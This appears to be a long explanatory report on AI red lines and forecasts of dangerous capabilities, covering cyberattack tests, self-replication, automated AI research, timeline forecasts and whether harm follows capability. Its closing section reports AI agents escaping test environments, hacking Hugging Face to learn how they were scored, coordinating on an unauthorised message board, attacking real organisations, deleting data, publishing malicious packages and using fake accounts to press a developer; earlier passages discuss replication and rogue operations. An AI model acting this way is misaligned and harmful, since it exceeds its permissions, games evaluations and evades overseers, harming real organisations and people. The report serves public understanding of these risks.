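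Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* is more cautious. The security firm found that the model could consistently find and exploit serious flaws in a range of targets, and judged that this could put real systems at meaningful risk, but the model did not succeed against fully hardened targets. The two findings are compatible if "hardened" means different things in the two sets of tests, or if the head start in Zero Energy explains the different results. The institute plans to run separate tests in which the model starts outside the network and in which it starts with a foothold, which should help to settle this.

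Zero Energy did not test an attack on a power station or water system, social engineering of the public, or a race against patching. The closest published result to an attack on such infrastructure is from Cooling Tower, the institute's simulation of an industrial control system. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 tries, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AI therefore has much of the ability the organisers describe in the autonomous-attack item, and the main unknown is how it would perform against defenders who try to stop it.

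The proposed line depends on how a model is released as well as what it can do. GPT-6.2 Astra is on sale with its safeguards on, and OpenAI gives fuller cyber access only to users it has vetted, so its release is not uncontrolled. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than GPT-5.6 Sol. If someone stole or published the weights (the numbers that make up a trained system) of such a model, those protections would no longer restrict whoever ran it, and the line would be crossed without any further progress in AI.

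### Self-replication

A system would cross the organisers' line on self-replication if it were able to copy itself, even if it never did. The organisers cite a median forecast of 2027 from *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities*, Google DeepMind's 2024 safety evaluations by Phuong and colleagues. The experts thought AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025.

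In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI could already copy itself. They tested two freely downloadable models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, by connecting them to software that let them operate a computer and telling them to replicate. The Meta model produced a separate, working copy of itself in 50% of trials, and the Alibaba model in 90%.

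Those models' weights were already on the computer, and nobody was trying to stop them. Under such conditions, replication mostly requires copying files and starting a program. To survive in the world, a system guarded by its developer would have to get hold of its own weights, pay for or break into computers powerful enough to run them, and keep running while its developer and the owners of those computers tried to shut it down. The forecast that the organisers cite was about spreading on the internet, so the Fudan result does not show that the forecast came true early.

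The AI Security Institute built RepliBench, a set of tests for these separate steps. In April 2025, Black and colleagues reported that the best model they tried could do many of them but still struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would keep running reliably. They concluded that models did not yet pose a credible threat of self-replication. In its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the institute reported that two leading models had success rates above 60% on its replication tests, but it thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed.

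These 2025 scores predate the Zero Energy result, and a model that can take over a well-defended network has a better chance of seizing computers to run on. The scores therefore probably understate what the best models of late 2026 could do. A more informative test would run every step in sequence inside a sealed replica of the internet, with people hunting for the model's copies. If the model succeeded, switching off one machine would no longer be enough to stop it. That would also bear on another of the organisers' proposals, a ban on systems that people cannot immediately terminate.

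Negotiators would have to decide whether to ban any system that can copy itself in a laboratory or only systems that can survive and spread against opposition. The broader ban would cover models that people have been downloading since 2024, which no government can recall. Probably no existing system would fall under the narrower ban, though one might soon.

### Self-improvement

The same proposed line covers AI systems that can significantly improve themselves without human authorisation. Most of the evidence so far is about a less dramatic case, in which AI agents do part of a company's research under human direction.

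OpenAI aimed to build an automated "research intern" by September 2026, a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published that month, it said it had reached the goal by its own measurements. Its next target is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. People at the company still set the research priorities and decide which results to pursue.

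In a second *Research acceleration* post in November, OpenAI estimated that, on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, its agents finished 46% without help in October, up from 23% in March. Performance varied widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but failed 75% of the time at writing the code that serves models to users. Longer tasks also needed more supervision. Fortune (2026) noted in September that a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the tasks lasting four to eight hours that OpenAI's agents succeeded at.

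A doubling in the tasks that agents do unaided need not double the pace of research. If agents instantly did 46% of all the work in a research project, people would still have to do the other 54%, so the project would go at most 1/0.54, or about 1.9, times as fast. This is only an illustration, because OpenAI's 46% covers only tasks of one length. The limit would be ten times at 90% and a hundred times at 99%. Most of the acceleration would come from automating the last few per cent, so progress could look modest for a long time and then speed up abruptly, leaving governments little warning.

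People expect judgement about which experiments are worth running to be the part of research that humans keep longest. A test could measure an AI system's judgement by having it choose experiments and draw conclusions while a fixed coding agent runs the experiments, then comparing its results with those of human experts given the same computing power.

If the AI system matched the experts, it would no longer be safe to assume that choosing experiments will remain a human job. But people would still have chosen which problems to study, and this would not be recursive self-improvement unless the AI produced by the research did the next round of research better.

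In London in December 2025, 76 experts discussed possible red lines at the Athens Roundtable, a conference on AI and the law. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* records that participants thought AI-driven self-improvement had already begun, in the sense that companies use AI systems to train and improve other AI systems. They worried that any threshold along a continuous process would look arbitrary. The organisers avoided choosing one and based their wording on whether a person authorised the improvement. But a manager could authorise a month of automated research in advance and may understand very little of what follows.

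### Lines that people already cross

Several of the proposed prohibitions cover capabilities that AI systems already have. One would ban systems that deceive users into believing they are talking to a human, which chatbots and cloned voices can already do. The remaining uncertainty is whether governments will forbid such deception and catch those responsible.

The same goes for mass surveillance. The Global Call's organisers say that in early 2026 Anthropic refused to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. The two sides would have had little reason to fight over those terms if both uses were far off.

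AI-generated images of child sexual abuse are already causing harm. The Future Society notes that reports of them rose sharply in 2025, and that the British regulator Ofcom and the European Commission have opened formal investigations into major AI companies over sexualised deepfakes of children.

Large-scale superhuman persuasion is different because that red line applies only if an AI system persuades people better than human experts can. Participants at the Roundtable suggested measuring this with controlled studies of people working with and without AI. They also expected disputes over how much influence counts as "material" manipulation and how to prove that an AI system caused it. Until people agree on a measure, no one can judge whether a forecast of when this capability will arrive is right.

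### How the forecasts did

The table lists the dated forecasts beside the evidence. Some forecasts are weaker than others, because the cyber entry is an expectation that officials described after the fact and both research entries are a company's targets for itself.

| Capability | Forecast or target | Evidence by early December 2026 | Still missing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching the best expert team on the virology test | After 2030 | OpenAI's o3 did so by April 2025 | Proof that high scores carry over to laboratory work | Came about five years early or more |
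| Novices completing laboratory tasks with AI | 27% success in mid-2025 | 5.2%, against 6.6% without AI | A trial with current models | Forecast far too high |
| Taking over the UK institute's hardest network | Not before 2027 | Success in every completed run by two models | Active defenders, and a start from outside the network | Came early, by at least a few weeks |
| Replicating and spreading on the internet | Late 2025 at the earliest, median 2027 | Copies in controlled tests, and many of the separate steps | Survival against people trying to stop it | Cannot be scored yet |
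| Automated research intern | September 2026 | OpenAI says it reached the goal | An outside measurement | On time, by the company's own account |
| Automated AI researcher | March 2028 | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks done unaided | Long projects, and the choice of problems | Not yet due |
| Superhuman persuasion | None with a date | No agreed test | A definition and a measure | Cannot be scored |

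AI systems passed the virology and cyber tests sooner than people expected, but they helped novices in the laboratory much less than people expected. Three results are too few to establish a rule, but they are a reason to doubt the common assumption that every AI forecast is too slow and that all the dates should move forward. Moving them all forward in 2025 would have improved a prediction about the virology test but worsened one about the laboratory trial.

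## Forecasts of when AI could far surpass people, and how good they have been

Testers have no test for whether AI far surpasses people in general, though they can check for specific abilities such as breaking into a network. So forecasters extend a trend they can measure, build a model of AI research, or ask well-informed people when they expect it to happen. Recent forecasts range from 2027 to the second half of the century.

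### Extrapolating the length of tasks

The best-known trend comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. It rates a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to do it. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, skilled contractors and AI agents attempt the same tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR then fits a curve to each model's results, giving its chance of success at every task length. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%.

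The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long the tasks take a person, and the model usually finishes much faster. The tasks are self-contained and a computer can score them, which is untrue of most jobs, so a model with this horizon may not be able to do every job that takes a person two hours.

Horizons have grown roughly exponentially. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) reports that by October METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 was about 129 days. It also gives a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

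To turn this into a date, a forecaster picks a target length and works out how many doublings separate it from the current one:

number of doublings = log₂(target length ÷ current length)

time needed = number of doublings × doubling time

A month of full-time work is about 167 hours. To grow from 12 hours to 167, the horizon has to double about 3.8 times (log₂(167 ÷ 12)), which takes 490 days at 129 days per doubling. Counting from early February 2026, it would reach one month in June 2027. The table repeats the calculation for longer tasks and other doubling times.

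| Target length | Doublings | If every 89 days | If every 129 days | If every 196 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 10.7 | September 2028 | November 2029 | November 2031 |

Forecasts based on the same measurement have given dates almost five years apart. Making the target task ten times longer adds 3.3 doublings, or between 10 and 21 months. Requiring more reliability also delays the date. In May 2026, an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes, meaning it could complete tasks of that length 80% of the time. At 129 days per doubling, AI would complete month-long tasks 80% of the time by May 2028, eleven months later than it would reach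 50% reliability on them.

The starting point is uncertain too. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon. The two ends are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 15 months at the middle rate. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks, and it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10%, but a systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. That would shift the forecast dates by about five months, much less than the choice of target or doubling time does.

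Multiplying task length by the same factor may not always add the same amount of difficulty, either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks get hardly any harder for AI between about 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. GPT-4's horizon was under four minutes in 2023, so some of the rapid growth since then was within this easier range. That is a reason to be wary of the 89-day figure. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues more broadly that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, so whether progress looks exponential depends partly on the measure.

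The worst problem is that nobody knows which row of the table, if any, corresponds to AI that surpasses people. A system might do ten-year programming projects with clear goals and still be poor at deciding which project is worth doing. In November METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

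### Modelling AI that speeds up AI research

The table assumes that the doubling time stays the same. If AI does more of the research that improves AI, it should get shorter. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, builds this feedback into its forecasts, which concern three milestones:

- Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading AI company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than give up AI for coding
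- Superhuman AI Researcher, the same for the company's human researchers
- Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work

The simplest version of the forecast is based on how much AI speeds up programmers. In Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that AI makes them twice as fast, that the gain (the speed-up minus one) doubles every five months, and that an Automated Coder would correspond to a twentyfold speed-up. The gain must grow from 1 to 19, which takes log₂ 19, or about 4.2, doublings. That is about 21 months from August 2026, or May 2028. The result depends on an estimate of the current speed-up that comes partly from company employees rating their own productivity, and they may overrate it.

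Each author then combined several methods with personal judgement, assuming that development goes as fast as is technically feasible:

| Forecast for Automated Coder, August 2026 | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

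The three work together on the same model and use the same evidence. They nearly agree on how early the milestone could come, but their estimates of how late it could come are forty years apart.

In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts earlier in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, after METR investigated Anthropic's research from inside the company. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises METR's findings that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculate that AI alone was making progress 1.7 times faster. They all now think a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and they give Top-Expert-Dominating AI a 35–65%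 chance of arriving before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

Their model had not predicted this. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version gave less than a 4% chance of a 1.7-fold acceleration by November. They acknowledge the failure and have not settled on an explanation. They checked the new forecast with several methods, whose central dates for the Superhuman AI Researcher range from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods rely on METR's estimate, so their rough agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

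METR's estimate is also hard for outsiders to check. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and much of that evidence had more than one plausible interpretation. The estimate deserves weight because METR saw evidence from inside the company, but it covers one company over a short period.

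AI could automate AI research without far surpassing people. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, calculates that superintelligence would follow within a year if the acceleration compounds, but calls this a naive extrapolation. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, explains that it might not compound, because research needs computing power for experiments as well as the labour that better AI supplies. The recent doubling in pace rules out the view that computing power was already a hard limit, though it could become one later. Davidson therefore now thinks it much more likely that AI will soon do all AI research, but only moderately more likely that an explosive rise will follow.

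### Expert panels and forecasting platforms

The Forecasting Research Institute (2025) surveys a wider group through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). The panel started with 339 experts from computer science, the AI industry, economics and policy, who answer questions roughly every month, as do superforecasters and members of the public. The method relies on individual errors partly cancelling out, so it works badly if most of the panel has missed the same development.

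In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters when more than half of its panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80% chance before 2100 and, if it happens, expected it in 2050. The corresponding 25th and 75th percentile dates were 2039 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median date of 2047.

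The panel's often-quoted date of 2050 for AGI leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the medians to include it puts the chance of AGI at roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so the chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s.

The panel's definition is demanding, and a majority of panellists would have to agree that a system had met it, which could take time. The panel also answered before the AI break-ins of the summer, the mathematical results of the autumn and METR's assessment of Anthropic, so its date is probably later than the one the same people would give now. The AI researchers' median forecast of 2047 for high-level machine intelligence is older still, from 2023.

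Platforms such as Metaculus avoid this delay by letting anyone enter a forecast and revise it at any time. They combine the forecasts and score people once the outcome is known. But a person forecasting AGI for 2045 may wait two decades for a score, so the reward for accuracy is weak on the long-range questions where governments most want it. Metaculus's long-running question on general AI requires a system to pass a long conversation test and exams in knowledge and programming, and to assemble a complicated model car. The forecast date therefore depends partly on progress in robotics, and AI could transform research years before it met all the requirements.

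### What laboratory leaders and other prominent researchers expect

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, gave a provisional 65% chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028, Digg reported in *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Legg uses the term for an AI system that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do, a lower bar than outperforming the best professionals.

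Demis Hassabis, another co-founder, expects AGI within two to three years, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'* (2026), but he defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has suggested testing whether an AI trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity. Few professionals could do that, so Legg's milestone could arrive well before Hassabis's without either forecast being wrong.

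March 2028 is OpenAI's target for an automated AI researcher, and the company has not published a probability of meeting it. A system could also meet the target and still be mediocre at law or management.

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November that there was a "high risk" of an AI takeover within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). For a takeover to happen, AI systems would have to be capable enough, act against people, and win. Someone could therefore accept Legg's 65% and still think a takeover unlikely.

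LEAP's experts gave much lower odds to a related event. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 1%, even if AI progress is rapid. It is unclear how far they disagree with Christiano, because a takeover might kill fewer people and he gave no figure. Some people would call a 5% chance of a takeover a high risk.

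### Forecasts that events overtook

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 80 experts and 89 superforecasters predicted, among other things, whether AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. The experts gave this an 8.6% chance and the superforecasters 2.3%, and AI did it in July 2025. Overall, however, neither subject knowledge nor general forecasting skill gave a clear advantage. The two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 questions with known answers by mid-2025, according to the institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*.

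AI progress in mathematics surprised forecasters again in 2026. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, some of the most famous in mathematics. Mathematicians used AI to prove one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, in November 2026. Spread evenly over the years to 2040, the 60% forecast would have put only about 6% on this happening by the end of 2026, though the proof alone doesn't make the forecast wrong.

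Forecasts of task length became outdated even faster. In the spring 2026 survey, experts predicted that the longest 80% horizon would rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of the year. METR published a figure of just over three hours for Mythos Preview before the survey closed. Cotra, who works at METR, guessed in January that the 50% horizon would be 24 hours by December, but by March considered that guess much too conservative.

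Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with AI progress over the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most, and experts had underestimated it somewhat less. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months generally took six to eighteen months.

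### Forecasts that slipped or changed

Public figures have a much worse record in AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026). Of the five predictions it had settled by September, only the one about the Olympiad medal came true. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Dario Amodei's that it would write 90% of code by that year. The ledger selects the loudest predictions and counts one that comes true a year late as a miss, so it contradicts Todd less than it seems to, although a one-year error may still matter to a planner.

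Some people who follow the technical evidence closely have also thought AI might progress faster than it did. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) writes that he had thought models might reach an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5, released that month, reached a little over two hours.

The record of *AI 2027* is harder to judge. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described AI taking over AI research during 2027, but later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later. FutureSearch (2025), which helped write the scenario's timeline forecast, later recalled that it had expected superhuman coders to take about three times as long to arrive as the other forecasters expected.

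Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress in 2025 was about 65% as fast as the AI 2027 scenario had predicted. They raised that figure to 75% when more data arrived. At the start of 2026, Kokotajlo's median forecast for the arrival of an Automated Coder was late 2029. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved it to mid-2028, and the August update moved it to November 2027.

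The scenario predicted faster progress than occurred in 2025, but its predictions for 2027 may turn out to be close. Kokotajlo was right to change his forecast in response to evidence. But his median moved by two years in eight months, so nobody should treat the newest value as accurate to within a few months.

Simple extrapolation has sometimes predicted AI progress well. AI models had been improving steadily on ForecastBench, which compares their predictions with those of people. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several models had caught up with superforecasters, roughly as the trend implied. Forecasts of when AI could far surpass people lack the fixed measure and clear endpoint that this trend had.

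### What sceptics dispute

Sceptics argue that the tests are too unlike real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from a general index of benchmark scores, with data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimated horizons were 33 times longer than the same models' horizons on OpenAI's own work and 41 times longer than on Google's.

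Other evidence supports this. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for employees. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Developers can train models intensively on tasks whose answers a computer can check, but it is much harder to train judgement about what to investigate this way.

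However, a large gap need not mean a long delay. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, which would take about 21 months at 129 days per doubling. If the gap stayed constant, AI would therefore reach a given length of real task about 21 months after reaching that length on METR's tests. Naam's more serious objection to the fast dates is that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly than forecast between June and October. If that continues, the fast dates are wrong by far more than two years.

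Four months is a short period to base this on. The internal measure is also flawed, because if people at OpenAI give AI some jobs that no one could complete as described, even an excellent model might never reach 80%. A better check would be to have skilled people attempt a random sample of the same jobs under the same conditions.

Another objection is that growth in the inputs to progress will slow. *METR time horizons now 10x year* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and training rewards its successes. Companies could expand reinforcement learning quickly while it used little of their computing power, but once it takes a sizeable share, it can grow only as fast as their total supply. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in computing power and staff to slow, but they think AI research labour can make up for it, and METR found no bottleneck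 at Anthropic that would prevent further acceleration. Still, the doubling time since 2024 could be unusually short even if AI has started to speed up research, so it would be unwise to rely on the 89-day column alone.

The third complaint is that forecasters share incentives and social circles. Company leaders benefit when investors expect powerful AI soon, and the AI Futures Project campaigns for an industry-wide pause. The social circle is also small. In her post about METR's assessment, Cotra thanks Greenblatt, Kokotajlo and Lifland for their help. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Greenblatt and Lifland in his August estimate, and the November forecast used METR's figures and a model by Davidson. When these people all move their dates forward in the same week, it counts as one or two pieces of evidence rather than five.

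Shared bias can't explain results that outsiders can check, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Over the past eighteen months, superforecasters, most of whom are outside this circle, made larger errors than the people inside it, and they underestimated progress. That is a good reason to take the early dates seriously, though a group that is right about mathematics and programming can still be wrong about everything else.

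### The range of current forecasts

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported experts' view that superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year. Most informed forecasters could accept that "may", at very different probabilities. These are the nearest figures they have given for AI that matches or outperforms people across most mental work:

| Source | Event | Probability or date |
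|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI better than top experts at virtually all tasks, if nobody deliberately slows down | 35–65% before 2028 |
| Shane Legg, November 2026 | Minimal AGI | 65% before 2028 |
| Demis Hassabis, October 2026 | AGI with the full range of human cognitive abilities | Within two to three years, no probability given |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Most panellists agree that AI outperforms strong professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | About 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050 |

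If the LEAP experts' 20% is spread evenly over the years to 2039, only two or three percentage points fall before 2028. Forecasts for that date therefore range from a few per cent to about 65%. Some of the difference comes from differing definitions and the months between the surveys, but much of it is real disagreement about whether AI's success on checkable tasks will carry over to other tasks.

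The high end deserves more weight than it did a year ago, because recent progress has been faster than most forecasts predicted. But the high end still relies heavily on one redacted assessment and on a few people who consult each other. The low end comes from a broader group whose answers are out of date. The probabilities for AI that far surpasses people should be somewhat lower than those in the table for the same year, because the systems in the table would have to improve further.

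## Whether harm follows quickly once a capability exists

Forecasts of AI's abilities don't predict when those abilities will cause harm. The argument for urgency also requires harm to follow quickly once a capability exists, and a capability alone doesn't ensure that. For example, nuclear-armed states have been able to destroy each other's cities for decades and have not done so.

### Four conditions for harm

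Four things have to come together before a dangerous capability causes a catastrophe:

- an AI system that has the capability
- a person, or the system itself, disposed to use it harmfully
- access to real targets
- defences that fail

The chance of harm is the product of the four probabilities, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is an 80% chance that by 2028 an AI system can shut down a national power grid. Anyone who runs such a system has a 2% chance of wanting to attack a grid, or of running a system that would attack one unprompted. An attacker has a 20% chance of getting into a real grid's computers and then a 25% chance of beating its defenders. With one operator, the chance of a successful attack is:

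0.80 × 0.02 × 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.0008, or 0.08%

Someone can therefore be fairly sure that the capability is near and still put the chance of catastrophe from a single operator at 1 in 1,250. But there will rarely be only one operator. Each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding if the capability exists, so with n independent operators the overall chance of catastrophe is 0.80 × (1 − 0.999ⁿ).

| Assumption | Chance of a successful attack |
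|---|---|
| One operator | 0.08% |
| 100 independent operators | 7.6% |
| 1,000 independent operators | 51% |
| 1,000 operators facing one defence that stops all of them or none | 20% |
| One operator whose system is also good at getting in (80%) and at evading defenders (75%) | 1% |

The last line matters because the steps probably depend on one another. A system skilled enough to shut down a grid is likely to be good at reaching it and avoiding detection too, so multiplying estimates made for weaker systems gives too low an answer. A shared defence lowers the chance that at least one attacker succeeds, but if it fails, many attackers could succeed at once.

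Many people are willing to cause some harm. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious operations in seven areas, including cyber operations, surveillance and biological misuse, that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Far fewer people want to cause a catastrophe. The hard part of making a biological weapon may be the laboratory work, a physical step with no equivalent in a cyberattack. Chatbots gave novices no measurable help with this work in 2025.

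### The argument that AI is a normal technology

*AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, makes the best-known case that harm will come slowly. The Knight First Amendment Institute published it in April 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean minor. Their argument has three premises.

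Methods, applications and adoption move at different speeds. Researchers may improve AI methods very quickly, but companies must then build products with them, and people and organisations must change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until owners redesigned the factories around production lines. Self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because developers could not safely put unreliable cars on the roads at full scale to improve them.

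Narayanan and Kapoor's second premise is that risk arises mainly when people deploy AI, rather than when companies develop it. They argue that an organisation will not trust a system with important decisions until the system has done well with less important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone gave it control of anything important.

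Third, they argue that the best defences lie outside the model. A marketer and a criminal can ask a model for the same persuasive email, so training it to refuse will either block honest users or miss dishonest ones. Email filters and browser warnings work against the criminal whether a person or a model wrote the message. For biological weapons, the equivalent is to screen purchases of the materials.

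If all three hold, society has time to adapt, and governments should build resilience, the capacity to limit damage when something goes wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and denies defenders useful tools. They support early-warning systems, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, which would help even if their view of AI is wrong.

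They would object to the table above because they think probabilities of AI catastrophe have no sound basis. They are right that nobody knows the true figures, but the arithmetic still helps identify which facts matter, such as how many people can run a system. The essay also describes what they consider the median outcome, while the argument for urgency concerns worse outcomes that are still likely enough to prepare for.

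The essay also excludes military AI, so it offers no reason to delay a ban on giving AI the authority to launch nuclear weapons.

### Harms that need no wide adoption

Slow adoption protects people only from harms that depend on widespread use. An economy takes decades to reorganise around a new technology because millions of firms have to change. But a criminal who wants to break into a hospital's computers needs just one working copy of a model, and doesn't have to retrain staff or satisfy a regulator.

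The essay's account of adoption counts against its conclusion. Defenders are organisations, and if organisations are slow to adopt AI, they will also be slow to adopt AI defences. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that defenders can probe their own systems first, and they cite Google's use of language models to find flaws in open-source software. That works well when one software maker can fix a flaw for everybody, but less well when thousands of hospitals and water companies must each install the fix.

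A second reply is that AI companies already use their own models internally, before any customer adopts them. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic considers some kinds of misalignment (an AI system acting against its developer's or user's intentions) more likely to cause catastrophic harm through its own internal use than through customers' use. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR studied agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), METR found that those agents could plausibly start a small rogue operation (one running without the company's knowledge or permission), but not one that would be hard to shut down.

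A single careless or malicious actor may also be enough to cause harm. The essay notes that self-driving companies with poor safety records, such as Uber and Cruise, did badly in the market. But the market can only discipline companies this way if everyone else survives the accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that a very large company's mistake might "take down civilization with it", and they propose decentralising AI. That would increase the number of operators, and in the invented example, going from 100 operators to 1,000 raised the risk from 7.6% to 51%. Decentralising helps only if defences improve faster than the number of potential attackers grows.

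### Break-ins during tests in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment. The agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, to find out how an evaluation was scoring them. TechCentral.ie's *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that 1,200 agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board despite measures to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

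Nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), and later found a fourth incident. All four happened during exercises where Claude had to retrieve a secret piece of data from a simulated network. According to the instructions, there was no internet access, but the outside firm that built the exercises had left it on by mistake.

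In September, Anthropic described damage done by its models. Claude Opus 4.7 treated a real company as its fictional target, downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials leaked by one of them to enter a security company's database. An internal research model stopped its attack after identifying its surroundings as real, but when Anthropic reran it from earlier points, it usually continued.

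Anthropic at first thought the incidents were closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation, but it changed its mind after further experiments. Researchers edited the record of the Mythos 5 run to make it clearer that the internet was real, then let the model continue. The model acknowledged more possible harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured finishing the task. It found no attempt to hide, no coordination between models and no aim beyond the exercise. It believes proper isolation from the internet would have prevented all four incidents.

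The UK AI Security Institute deliberately left internet access on in a separate test of Mythos 5. The model took unauthorised actions affecting real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that in one case the model used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code.

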